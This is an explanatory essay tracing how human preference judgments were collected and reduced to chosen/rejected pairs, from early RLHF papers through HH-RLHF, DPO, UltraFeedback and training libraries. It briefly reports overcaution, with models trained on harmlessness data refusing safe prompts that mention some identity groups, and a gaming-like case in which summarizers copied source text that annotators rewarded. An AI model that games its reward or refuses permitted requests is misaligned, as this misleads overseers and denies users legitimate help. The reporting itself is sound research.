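In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the score. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the clip in which "better things happen". They had four answers, one on each arrow key: left, right, up for "tie" and down for "can't tell". A typical answer took three to five seconds. The robot tasks used about 700 answers each and the games 5,500 each. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give.

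The two extra keys had different meanings. For a task in which the robot had to keep a pendulum upright, the instructions told contractors to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen over and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. The researchers left "can't tell" answers out of the database and stored a tie as half a vote for each clip.

Counting a tie as half a vote for each clip affects how the reward model scores them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if the model scores one clip two points above the other, it gives that clip an 88% chance of winning. The penalty is 0.13 if the higher-scoring clip wins and 2.13 if it loses, so the penalty for a tie is their average, 1.13. If the two scores are equal, the penalty for a tie falls to 0.69. Training therefore pushes the scores of tied clips together, which would not have happened if the researchers had dropped ties.

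They also allowed for human error by assuming that a contractor presses a key at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance that the contractor picks the higher-scoring option therefore never rises above 95%, however large the gap in scores.

"Preference" is an odd word for these contractors' answers, because they were applying somebody else's rule. For the one-legged robot, they had to pick the one that moved further to the right or, if that was close, the one that was higher off the ground. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed, but the games and robot tasks have a real score, which allows a better check. The researchers could replace the contractors with a program that always chose the higher-scoring clip. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except in one task where they were better. In the driving game Enduro, contractors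 gave credit for getting closer to the cars ahead, and the player trained on their answers beat one trained on the game's own score. In Q*bert, where short clips are confusing, the player trained on human answers never got past the first level.

With a conversation there is no real score to check against.

### Best of four

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. In two tasks, a language model continued a passage from a novel, and annotators picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. In two others, the model summarized news articles or Reddit posts, and annotators picked the best of four summaries. The software at Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, took in a passage with four candidate texts and returned a number from 0 to 3, so an annotator could not answer "none of these"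 or "two of these are equally good".

The team trained the reward model to predict the same choice it had asked annotators to make, one text out of four. If the model scores all four equally, it gives the annotator's choice a 25% chance, for a penalty of 1.39. If it scores the chosen text one point above the other three, the chance rises to 48% and the penalty falls to 0.74. The training data record which text the annotator chose, but not how the annotator would have ordered the other three.

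The main style models used about 5,000 judgments and the summarizers up to 60,000. Agreement was poor. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other on 62% of the happy continuations and 61% of the Reddit summaries, and the annotators agreed with each other on 38% and 46%. (The paper's main text gives those last two figures as agreement between annotators and researchers, but the breakdown in its appendix puts that at 44% and 38%.)

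The summarizers then copied text from the source, though nobody had asked them to. The best-trained one copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the instructions told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The researchers also suspected that some annotators simply checked for copying because it is quick. The annotators' answers, numbers from 0 to 3, were consistent with either explanation, and the team didn't catch the problem during training.

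The form also gave annotators no way to raise an alarm. A programming error once reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever annotators liked least. Annotators had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and soon the model wrote nothing else, even when the opening text was innocent. The researchers, who were asleep at the time, later suggested letting any annotator stop a training run, as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop the line.

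They also suggested that, instead of choosing between summaries, people could describe what was wrong with one or correct it. Two annotators who disagree about which fault matters most might still agree that both faults are real.

### A nine-point scale

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept to Reddit summaries and cut the four options to two, but made the task much more elaborate. Annotators first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they took them to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. Then they read the post and rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better. They could also write explanations and complaints. The team collected 64,832 comparisons and trained the reward model on which summary annotators preferred.

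The researchers also used the confidence marks to choose between reward models. For each annotator, they worked out how confident a mark had to be before they would expect to agree with it 80% of the time, and used only the judgments that met that threshold. They also read the explanations. They reviewed 20 of the starkest cases in which annotators rated the first three sentences of a news article above the professionally written summary, and found good reasons for most of them. In 13 the written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The researchers therefore kept a fuller record for their own use than they gave the reward model, which is roughly what Star and Griesemer would expect of a boundary object.

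In 2020, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. This looks far better than in 2019, but two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time. A fairer measure is how far each group got from chance to perfect agreement. For Reddit summaries, the researchers covered 48% of that distance in 2019 and 46% in 2020, so the question had become no easier for them. The annotators went from 28% to 44%.

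The team had trained the annotators to reach this agreement. It showed recruits which summary the researchers had chosen and explained why, kept only those who agreed often enough, and fired the weakest performers. The researchers wanted summaries that were good by their own judgment, but they lacked the time to judge everything themselves. As they explained in the paper, "we hire labelers to do the comparisons for us". High agreement here means that annotators had learned the researchers' taste in summaries, which isn't the same as finding out what people prefer.

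Annotators still sometimes disagreed. In one Reddit post, a bride-to-be dreads shopping for a wedding dress because she grew up without her mother and is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. The other said she thought she would turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered the first inaccurate and the second accurate but beside the point. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second. Most pairs in the dataset had only one judge, so the preferred summary in a case like this would have depended on who judged it.

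The reward model also learned a bias toward longer summaries. The team asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the larger reward model preferred the improved versions. Overall, it did so 83% of the time, compared with 84% for a separate group of people. When the edits made a summary shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. The training labels did not record whether a longer summary had won because of its length or for some other reason.

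### Ratings, rankings and eleven yes-or-no questions

OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT had the most to fill in. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to rate each answer overall from 1 to 7 and to respond to eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. The team withdrew an earlier question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because annotators had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the text. After rating the answers one at a time, annotators ranked all four to nine answers to the prompt. They were encouraged on screen to give ties to answers of similar quality, and they could press a button to skip the task.

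The team dropped the ties and trained the reward model on the remaining rankings alone. It used the ratings and yes-or-no answers to compare finished models. A tie, which pulled two scores together in 2017, therefore had no effect in 2022. A reward model trained this way would probably score two answers differently even where people saw no difference, though the paper doesn't test this.

The meaning of a ranking also depended on the instructions. OpenAI told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when it collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same annotator could therefore correctly choose differently between the same two answers at each stage. A record with three columns has no field for which instruction applied.

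Annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group hired to check the results agreed 77% of the time.

### How one ranking becomes six records

Suppose somebody asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Answer A is to blot it, rinse with cold water and then use baking soda. Answer B is only to blot and rinse. Answer C is to scrub with hot water, which can set the stain, and answer D is to buy a new carpet. An annotator rates them 7, 6, 2 and 1, and ranks them A, B, C, D. The four answers form 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs.

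| Chosen | Rejected | What the annotator thought |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Both good, A slightly better |
| A | C | A far better |
| A | D | A far better |
| B | C | B far better |
| B | D | B far better |
| C | D | Both bad |

The pair format has the first two columns and the prompt. In the last row the "chosen" answer would ruin the carpet.

The six rows also look like six separate judgments, but they come from one person's ranking. If that person misread the question, all six may be wrong. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 rows, so a training program that weights every row equally gives it six times the weight of a ranking of four.

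The rows also look more orderly than separate judgments would. Six independent choices can come out in 64 ways, and 40 of those contain a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The ranking form rules out cycles, so someone who found none in the file might mistake their absence for evidence that people's preferences are consistent.

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem when it shuffled all the pairs together. Because each answer appeared in several pairs, the reward model overfitted (began to memorize the training examples) after a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking together and dividing their total penalty by the number of pairs, so that each ranking counted once. It could do this because it still had the rankings. Someone who receives only the shuffled rows can group them by prompt, but can't tell one person's ranking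 from several people's separate choices.

The mathematics did not require pairs. By the 1970s statisticians had a formula for whole rankings, which treats them as a series of choices: the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. Ziegler and colleagues had already used the formula's first step.

### Two chat replies

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people hold open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models. At each turn the annotator saw two replies. For the helpfulness data, annotators picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harm data, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. Anyone training one reward model on both kinds of data must first reverse the choices in the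 harm data, so that the reply the annotator picked counts as the rejected one.

Annotators marked their choice on the eight-point scale described earlier, but training used only which option they chose, not how strongly they preferred it. The dataset contained roughly 160,000 comparisons. Researchers at the company agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, which is 26% of the way from chance (50%) to perfect agreement.

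That low figure fits the design, since the company mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In 2017, a contractor who picked the left-hand robot was reporting that it had moved further to the right. By 2022, an annotator who picked the left-hand reply was judging it more helpful by their own definition of the word. Both choices are stored in the same form, as a winner and a loser, but only the second reflects much of the annotator's own opinion.

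The experiment also showed that which reply counts as "better" depends on the question people are asked. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people found less harmful, and the reverse was also true. A model trained on a mixture of the two could predict both.

| Study | What people judged | What annotators could say | What the team kept for training |
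|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Two short clips | Left, right, tie, can't tell | The winner; ties as half a vote each; no "can't tells" |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Four texts | Which is best | The same choice among four |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries | Which is better and how confidently, on nine points; written interpretations and comments | The winner |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Four to nine answers | A rating from 1 to 7, eleven yes-or-no answers, a ranking with ties, skip | Pairs from the ranking, without ties |
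| Bai and colleagues | Two chat replies | Which is more helpful, or more harmful, on eight points | The winner |

In 2019 the annotation interface limited what was recorded, since annotators could give only a single answer, all of which the team used. From 2020 on, annotators gave much more information, but some of it was lost after it was collected.

### Why compare instead of score?

Christiano and colleagues say people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but they don't publish a measurement of this. In their test of the two methods, a program that knew the real score stood in for people. On the robot tasks, learning from the program's comparisons worked much better than learning from its scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On the games, where the researchers had reduced every reward to little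 more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. The test is useful evidence about how a neural network learns from scores, but not about whether people can supply them.

The best evidence about people comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who first asked for ratings from 1 to 10 and then gave up on them. Two good annotators would use the scale differently, so the team had to adjust their numbers before comparing them. If most texts deserved a 7 or an 8, a lazy annotator could enter only 7s and 8s and still pass the quality checks. Annotators also shifted their standards as the model improved. The team accepted that ratings at their best carry more information than comparisons, but said that comparisons had been almost as useful in artificial tests. Its main complaint was that ratings made it hard to tell how well an annotator was working. That is a good reason to prefer comparisons,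 but it concerns the supervision of annotators, and the paper gives no figures for it.

Stiennon and colleagues defend their choice in a footnote that cites a paper about evaluating chatbots. Yet they evidently thought people could give scores too, since they also had annotators rate summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. They used the ratings to learn in what way a summary was better, and again for news articles, where the summaries differed so much in length that direct comparison was difficult.

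OpenAI had annotators rank several answers at once to collect data faster, since reading one prompt then yields many pairs. Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize. That is a reason to ask people, but it applies equally to asking them to rate answers and asking them to choose between answers.

None of these papers compares a reward model trained on people's ratings with one trained on the same people's comparisons at the same cost. It is still plausible that people give comparisons more consistently, as Thurstone and the food tasters assumed. But that is only a reason to ask for comparisons, not to discard people's confidence, ties or comments once they have given them. Stiennon and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of discarding such information. They found that judgments annotators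 had marked with low confidence improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but that leaving them out made the model worse. The confidence marks therefore carried information about how useful each judgment was, but the training formula weighted all judgments equally.

Lock-in can't explain much at this stage, because there was hardly any shared software. Stiennon and colleagues built their own website for annotators, and it displayed ratings as readily as comparisons. By the test proposed earlier, that teams with nothing to protect choose the format too, this seems to favor merit as the explanation. But the five papers have overlapping authors, so their choices were not independent. Paul Christiano is an author of the first four, and Dario Amodei of the first three and the Anthropic paper. Bai and colleagues name InstructGPT and LaMDA as recent projects particularly similar to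 theirs. InstructGPT came from the same circle of researchers. LaMDA is a Google chatbot, and its annotators gave absolute ratings.

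## Released datasets and training software, 2022 to 2026

Before 2022, a team that wanted to train a model on preferences usually had to hire annotators and write its own training code. Then Anthropic published HH-RLHF, a dataset of the comparisons behind its helpful and harmless assistant, and anyone could start from that. Free training programs followed that read files in much the same format.

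*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists five public datasets of human preferences, two of them from OpenAI. Four of the five included numerical scores. Anthropic's only ranked one reply above another, and the training programs came to expect that layout.

### What Anthropic's file holds

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) counts 160,800 training records and 8,552 test records in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. About 73% concern helpfulness and the rest harmlessness. Each record has two columns, "chosen" and "rejected", which hold whole conversations that are identical up to the model's last reply. The prompt has no column of its own, so a program has to recover it by comparing the two columns and keeping the part they share. The shared part averages about 155 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the final replies about 70, so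 roughly two-thirds of the text in each column also appears in the other.

The file omits the strength marks that annotators gave on the eight-point scale. Bai and colleagues also dropped all the closest comparisons, those marked with the weakest preference for either response.

The file doesn't identify the annotators either, although a small group did most of the work. When Anthropic first vetted its annotators, about 20 people accounted for roughly 80% of the data. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so the 169,000 records may come from only about 40,000 conversations. Bai and colleagues noticed that annotators often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. Researchers using the file can't check whether most annotators had this preference or only a few did.

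For the harmlessness records, annotators picked the more harmful reply, and the released file reverses their picks so that the less harmful reply is under "chosen". But the more harmful reply became the next turn of the conversation, so later prompts contain replies that annotators selected for being more harmful. Bai and colleagues thought this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised other teams to let annotators steer conversations towards the better reply.

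### Two audits

Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the "chosen" replies in the harmlessness part and judged each one by itself. They found only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model wrote nonsense or didn't understand the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and had been marked "chosen" because the other reply was worse. In one of these, a person asks how to pay someone off the books, and the model ends up recommending a website that sells slaves.

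The categories are rough. When the team labelled 400 records a second time, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though the share of records in each category hardly changed.

Training on these records had mixed effects on three small, older models with no previous safety training. GPT-2 Large refused almost nothing when trained only on the helpfulness records. When trained on the whole file, it refused 61% of unsafe requests, but also 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness records, and the model had apparently learned to treat mentions of some groups as a warning sign. When the team removed every record whose prompt named one of 50 identities, GPT-2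 Large's refusals of safe prompts fell to 23%. Such refusals also fell for one of the other models but rose slightly for the third.

The team counted refusals by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry". This method would also count replies in which a model apologized and said it didn't understand, and a large share of the "chosen" replies would have taught the model to respond that way.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined which human values the dataset contains. They drew up a list of seven values from philosophy and ethics journals, and five researchers assigned one value to each of 6,501 records. On 200 records that all five labelled, agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85).

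| Value | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the data heavily emphasise supplying information and rarely reflect justice or well-being. But the labels seem to follow the topic of the conversation more than the annotator's choice. A question about where to get a flu vaccine is labelled information seeking, and one about which branch of the military is largest is labelled wisdom and knowledge, regardless of which reply the annotator preferred.

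The team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over each column of the full dataset. It assigned wisdom and knowledge to 33.84% of the "chosen" conversations and 33.71% of the "rejected" ones, and justice to 1.76% of both. If annotators had consistently favoured replies expressing certain values, the columns should differ. The similarity may be partly because the classifier read at most 128 tokens. The average prompt is longer than that, so in many records the classifier probably never reached the replies that differed. The audit is good evidence of what people discussed with the model, but much weaker evidence of the values behind their choices.

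Obi and colleagues report at least 109,200 downloads of HH-RLHF and more than 156 models trained on it. Chehbouni and colleagues report more than 200 models and over 1,000 citations. Because a paper can cite the dataset without training on it, they also surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers citing Anthropic's work. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset as a benchmark for training methods or cited the work as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as a general consequence of making models safer, although Bai and colleagues had traced some of it to how they collected the data. These counts show that HH-RLHF was widely used, but they don't compare it with other preference datasets.

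### Why direct preference optimization needs a winner and a loser

In 2023 a new training method made files like this much more useful. The older method, which uses a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, requires a lot of computation and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains the language model directly on the stored pairs.

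The derivation starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from the starting model. That goal has an exact solution. Write πref(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward. The best possible model gives that answer with probability

π(y|x) = πref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here β sets how closely training keeps the model to its starting point, and it is unrelated to the earlier β that measured an annotator's consistency. If β is 1, adding one point to an answer's reward multiplies its probability relative to the other answers by about 2.7. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1, but nobody can compute it because it is a sum over every possible answer.

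Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around to get the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards. Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x), so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. The penalty for each record is then

loss = −log σ(β log(π(yw|x)/πref(yw|x)) − β log(π(yl|x)/πref(yl|x)))

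where yw is the winning answer, yl is the losing one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the same curve that turned a score gap into a probability before.

With β = 0.1, a common setting, the penalty starts at 0.69, as for a coin toss, because both logarithms are 0 before the model has changed. If training makes the winner 100 times as likely as before and the loser one hundredth as likely, the gap becomes 0.92, the implied probability that the winner wins rises to 72%, and the penalty falls to 0.34. In a 70-token answer, raising the probability of each token by only about 7% makes the whole answer 100 times as likely.

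The loss is undefined without one winner and one loser, so training penalizes one answer even if both are excellent.

As a workaround, someone can record a tie by entering the same two answers twice, once in each order. This pulls the answers' scores together, much as the half-votes of Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. But the tie then counts as two records and looks the same in the file as a disagreement between two people.

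Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version of Direct Preference Optimization for whole rankings, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds ties. But Rafailov and colleagues expected people to want to reuse public datasets instead of gathering new judgments. The largest dataset of human judgments on Cui and colleagues' list was Anthropic's, which came in pairs.

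Lambert thinks DPO mattered most because it made experimenting with this kind of training easier. It needs less computing power than the older method and is simpler to implement. These advantages of the pair format help engineers, but they have little to do with how well a pair captures what the annotator thought.

DPO and datasets of preference pairs also resemble the typewriters and typists in David's account of the keyboard, where each made the other more valuable. Each new dataset of pairs gave people another reason to use DPO, and new DPO users had a reason to publish pairs of their own. This is inferred from the timing and from what each needs, since nobody has measured the effect.

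### What the training programs accept

Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts public models and datasets, maintains TRL, a free library of programs for training models. Each program, called a trainer, requires data in a particular layout. In March 2026 Hugging Face listed fifteen trainers and marked ten of them as experimental.

| What a record must hold | All trainers | Trainers not marked experimental |
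|---|---|---|
| A chosen and a rejected answer | 4 | 2 (DPO and reward models) |
| Either such a pair or one answer marked good or bad | 2 | 0 |
| A prompt only | 5 | 2 |
| An answer in steps, each marked right or wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Text without any judgment | 3 | 1 |

Anyone who wants to train a model on a file of human judgments with a non-experimental trainer has to supply the judgments as pairs. The prompt-only trainers don't use stored judgments. The model writes answers during training, and they are scored by something else, which may well be a reward model trained on pairs.

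TRL has no dataset layout for a rating out of seven, a ranking of four answers or a written reason. According to its manual, a preference dataset is for choosing between "two or more possible completions", but the layout it gives holds only two.

Hugging Face also supplies code for converting one layout into another, and a table of the possible conversions. The code can turn a file of pairs into a file of single answers by marking every chosen answer "True" and every rejected one "False". The table lists no conversion the other way. Answers to different questions can't form a pair, and neither can two answers to the same question if both are marked "True".

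The existing conversion can mislabel answers. In the earlier carpet example, the annotator thought the two worst answers were both bad but ranked scrubbing with hot water above buying a new carpet, so the conversion marks scrubbing with hot water "True". Hugging Face warns users that both answers in a pair may be good or both bad, and suggests checking each answer's absolute rating first, for example with a reward model. But a reward model trained only on pairs has no fixed score separating good answers from bad, so the user still has to choose a cutoff.

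People can add more columns. Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* describes how the conversion code copies any extra columns into both new rows, so an annotator's ID or comment can stay with the data. But the guide to dataset types reserves no column for who made the judgment, whether it was a tie, how strong the preference was or the reason for it, and the standard DPO loss uses none of these.

PyTorch, one of the main machine learning frameworks, has its own training library, torchtune. *Preference Datasets*, from the manual for torchtune 0.4, specifies two columns, "chosen" and "rejected". In its first example, about a hole in someone's trousers, the chosen response is "Fix the hole" and the rejected one is "Take them off". Users can map columns with other names to these two, but both are required. A longer example uses Anthropic's dataset, and torchtune includes a ready-made command for loading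 the helpfulness part of that dataset.

Neither manual explains why preference data should look like this, as one would expect if the format has become infrastructure. The match with HH-RLHF suggests that the format came from Anthropic's file. TRL also has a variant with no prompt column, in which the prompt is included in both answers, as in Anthropic's file. Hugging Face recommends that variant for training reward models. This origin is inferred from the resemblance and from torchtune's choice of example.

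The evidence for lock-in is weaker. TRL's developers have added trainers that take single labelled answers, labelled steps or no stored judgments, so the software hasn't prevented anyone from trying alternatives to pairs. Both trainers for single labelled answers also accept pairs, so people can adopt the new method before they have new data, and their old data stays useful. If anything keeps people using pairs, it is probably the stock of free datasets more than the software.

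### Four scores become one pair

The best-documented case of such a conversion involves UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4, rather than people, judged all the answers. Cui and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, built it because human judgments were too slow and expensive for researchers outside the big companies. They took 63,967 prompts from six public collections and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each prompt, which gave 255,864 answers.

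GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and gave a reason for each score. It followed written standards for each score level and saw all four answers to a prompt together. In a separate step, it read each answer alone, wrote a critique with suggestions, and gave an overall score. The resulting record is much fuller than those in the human-annotated datasets on Cui and colleagues' list.

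Cui and colleagues needed pairs of better and worse answers to train a reward model, and they tried two ways of choosing the better one. They trained one model on the average of the four aspect scores and another on the overall score, adding several human datasets to both. The first matched human choices 71.0% of the time across four test sets and the second 69.9%. Most of the gap came from one test set, WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. They suggest that separate aspects may be more precise, or that GPT-4 may score more consistently when it is given all four answers at once. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two sets of scores differ in both respects.

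Hugging Face made the version that many people later used, and trained its chatbot Zephyr-7B-β on it. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the answer with the highest score becomes "chosen", and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes "rejected". This version has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs.

The rejected answer is therefore the second best of the four a third of the time and the worst a third of the time, but the pair doesn't record its rank. The pair also omits the hidden instructions that Cui and colleagues gave the answering models. These were chosen at random and told a model, for example, to be especially honest or especially helpful. As a result, the two answers in a pair might come from models following different instructions, even though the pair has only one prompt.

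Argilla, a company that makes software for inspecting and labelling data, found a more serious problem by reading the records. Its staff sorted the pairs by the rating of the chosen answer and saw that some of the top-rated answers were plainly bad. They then compared the ratings with GPT-4's critiques and found hundreds of cases where a very negative critique accompanied a rating of 10, the highest in the file. They reported the bug to the UltraFeedback team and Hugging Face, and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

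That is at most about 3% of the prompts, but the rule for making pairs maximized the damage. An answer with a false 10 almost always beats the other three, so it goes into the file as "chosen". The mistake would have been hard to detect from the pairs alone, since a bad "chosen" answer is normal as long as the other one was worse. Argilla could confirm the error because the original file still had the critiques.

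Argilla then remade the pairs using the average of the four aspect scores and trained a model of its own, Notus, on them. This avoided the faulty numbers, but it also changed what "chosen" meant. Suppose someone asks for three lines by a minor poet. Answer A supplies three, one of them invented. Answer B gives two real ones and admits that it doesn't know a third. GPT-4 might score them like this:

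| Aspect | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5 | 4 |
| Honesty | 3 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 5 |
| Instruction-following | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.25 |

Answer A is chosen if only helpfulness counts, and B if the scores are averaged. If helpfulness counts double, both answers get 4.2, and the file can't record a tie. They also tie, at 3, if each is judged by its lowest score. Whoever writes the conversion script therefore decides whether the model learns to invent a line of poetry or to admit it doesn't know, and the finished file doesn't show which rule was used.

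People have used more than one of these rules. Hugging Face's manual uses UltraFeedback as its example of a dataset that isn't compatible with TRL. The manual's sample script produces a file that marks each answer only as good or bad. The file is named for a single model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and a single aspect (helpfulness).

Argilla kept revising its version of UltraFeedback. Its *preference datasets for dpo* lists a later version without the prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Cui and colleagues had included questions from that test, so a model trained on UltraFeedback had already seen some of the questions it would later be tested on. Another version keeps all the rejected answers instead of a random one. Argilla's *UltraFeedback*, the manual page for a tool that repeats the method on new data, offers a single overall rating in place of the four aspects,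 which lowers the cost by making fewer requests to the judging model.

### What the labels favour

*Helpful or Safe?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether the binarized labels reflect general quality or one particular set of priorities. It compares the labels on 500 random pairs with the rankings of three automatic scorers. Two general-purpose scorers, Skywork and ArmoRM, agreed with the label on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs. The third, which scores only safety, agreed on 45.2%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness over safety.

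The 73.0% is the more trustworthy of the first two figures because Skywork, unlike ArmoRM, was not trained on UltraFeedback. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) lists five UltraFeedback scores among ArmoRM's outputs. Agreement of 73% is respectable, since InstructGPT's human annotators agreed with each other about as often, and the random choice of rejected answers must have produced some pairs of nearly equal quality.

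The safety scorer agreed with 226 of the 500 labels (45.2%), which is only slightly worse than chance. Coin tosses would match about 250, and would differ from that by 24 or more around 3% of the time. Near-chance agreement would be expected if most of the prompts have nothing to do with safety. For example, a scorer comparing the safety of two explanations of photosynthesis has to pick one on some irrelevant ground. The small shortfall below 50% could come from a real conflict in a minority of pairs, or from length, if GPT-4 favoured longer answers and the safety scorer detected more problems in them. A better test would use only prompts where safety is at stake, and pairs of similar length.

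Even if the conflict is real, binarization did not cause it. GPT-4 scored four aspects, none of which was safety, so keeping all four scores would not have provided a safety score. Cui and colleagues set the priorities when they chose what to ask GPT-4, and reducing the four scores to one choice only made those priorities harder to see.

### Pairs that nobody judged

Since a trainer needs only a winner and a loser, researchers have begun to ask which pairs are most useful. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) list Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 as open models built with UltraFeedback-style data, and compare ways of picking two answers from a pool of 30 models. UltraFeedback's method has a judge score four answers per prompt but uses only two. The paper's own methods predict which two answers will differ most in quality and have a judge compare only those. Models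 trained on the resulting pairs did as well as or better than models trained on earlier datasets, with as little as a sixth of the judged data.

One rule for labeling preference data requires no judge. It takes one answer from a very small model and one from a model in the same family about fifty times larger, and labels the larger model's answer "chosen". The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used this approach successfully, although Melikidze and colleagues found that it worked only for DPO, not for training reward models. It works for DPO because DPO requires only a direction in which to adjust the model. The resulting files have the same columns as Anthropic's, but "chosen" in them means that the answer came from the larger model.

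This is some evidence that pairs are good training material, but hardly any that they record preferences well, since the pairs here train a model well without recording any preferences.

Some researchers still use more of UltraFeedback than the preference pairs that others later made from it. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), which learns from ranked lists of answers, uses the dataset along with its original prompt for critiques and overall scores. *Vector Policy Optimization* trains a model on ArmoRM's five UltraFeedback scores separately, though it still measures success by the overall score alone. This work is possible because Cui and colleagues published the scores and critiques behind the pairs. Researchers can't do the same with HH-RLHF because its public file never included the ratings on the eight-point scale.

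## Annotation platforms and the people who fill in the form, 2019 to 2026

People still supply many of the judgments in preference datasets. Laboratories usually pay a company to find these annotators, provide the annotation interface and check their work.

### How a laboratory buys judgments

Lambert describes how a laboratory buys annotations. The laboratory first needs a vendor, and getting a good one depends partly on whom its staff know. Vendors have too few annotators to serve everyone, so they favour customers who are famous or have big budgets. The laboratory and the vendor then agree on guidelines, which can be long and full of awkward cases. The laboratory may have to book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead.

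A small contract typically lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones, because the early batches reveal misunderstandings. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the annotators still keep comparing answers from a model the team has lost confidence in. Lambert thinks laboratories have probably spent millions of dollars on judgments that were never used in a finished model.

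Changing the form in the middle of such a contract is awkward. If a team finds out in week three that annotators need an "about the same" button, the annotators keep filling in the old form while the team adds it.

The default contract often forbids the buyer from publishing the data. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

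The annotators for the research datasets came from a handful of suppliers. InstructGPT's 40 contractors came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, which had also supplied the annotators for Ziegler and colleagues. Bai and colleagues used Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where anyone can post small paid tasks. The PRISM team recruited through Prolific, which finds participants for academic studies. The choice of supplier affects whose preferences the dataset records. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, while Anthropic's were mostly white.

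### The market in 2026

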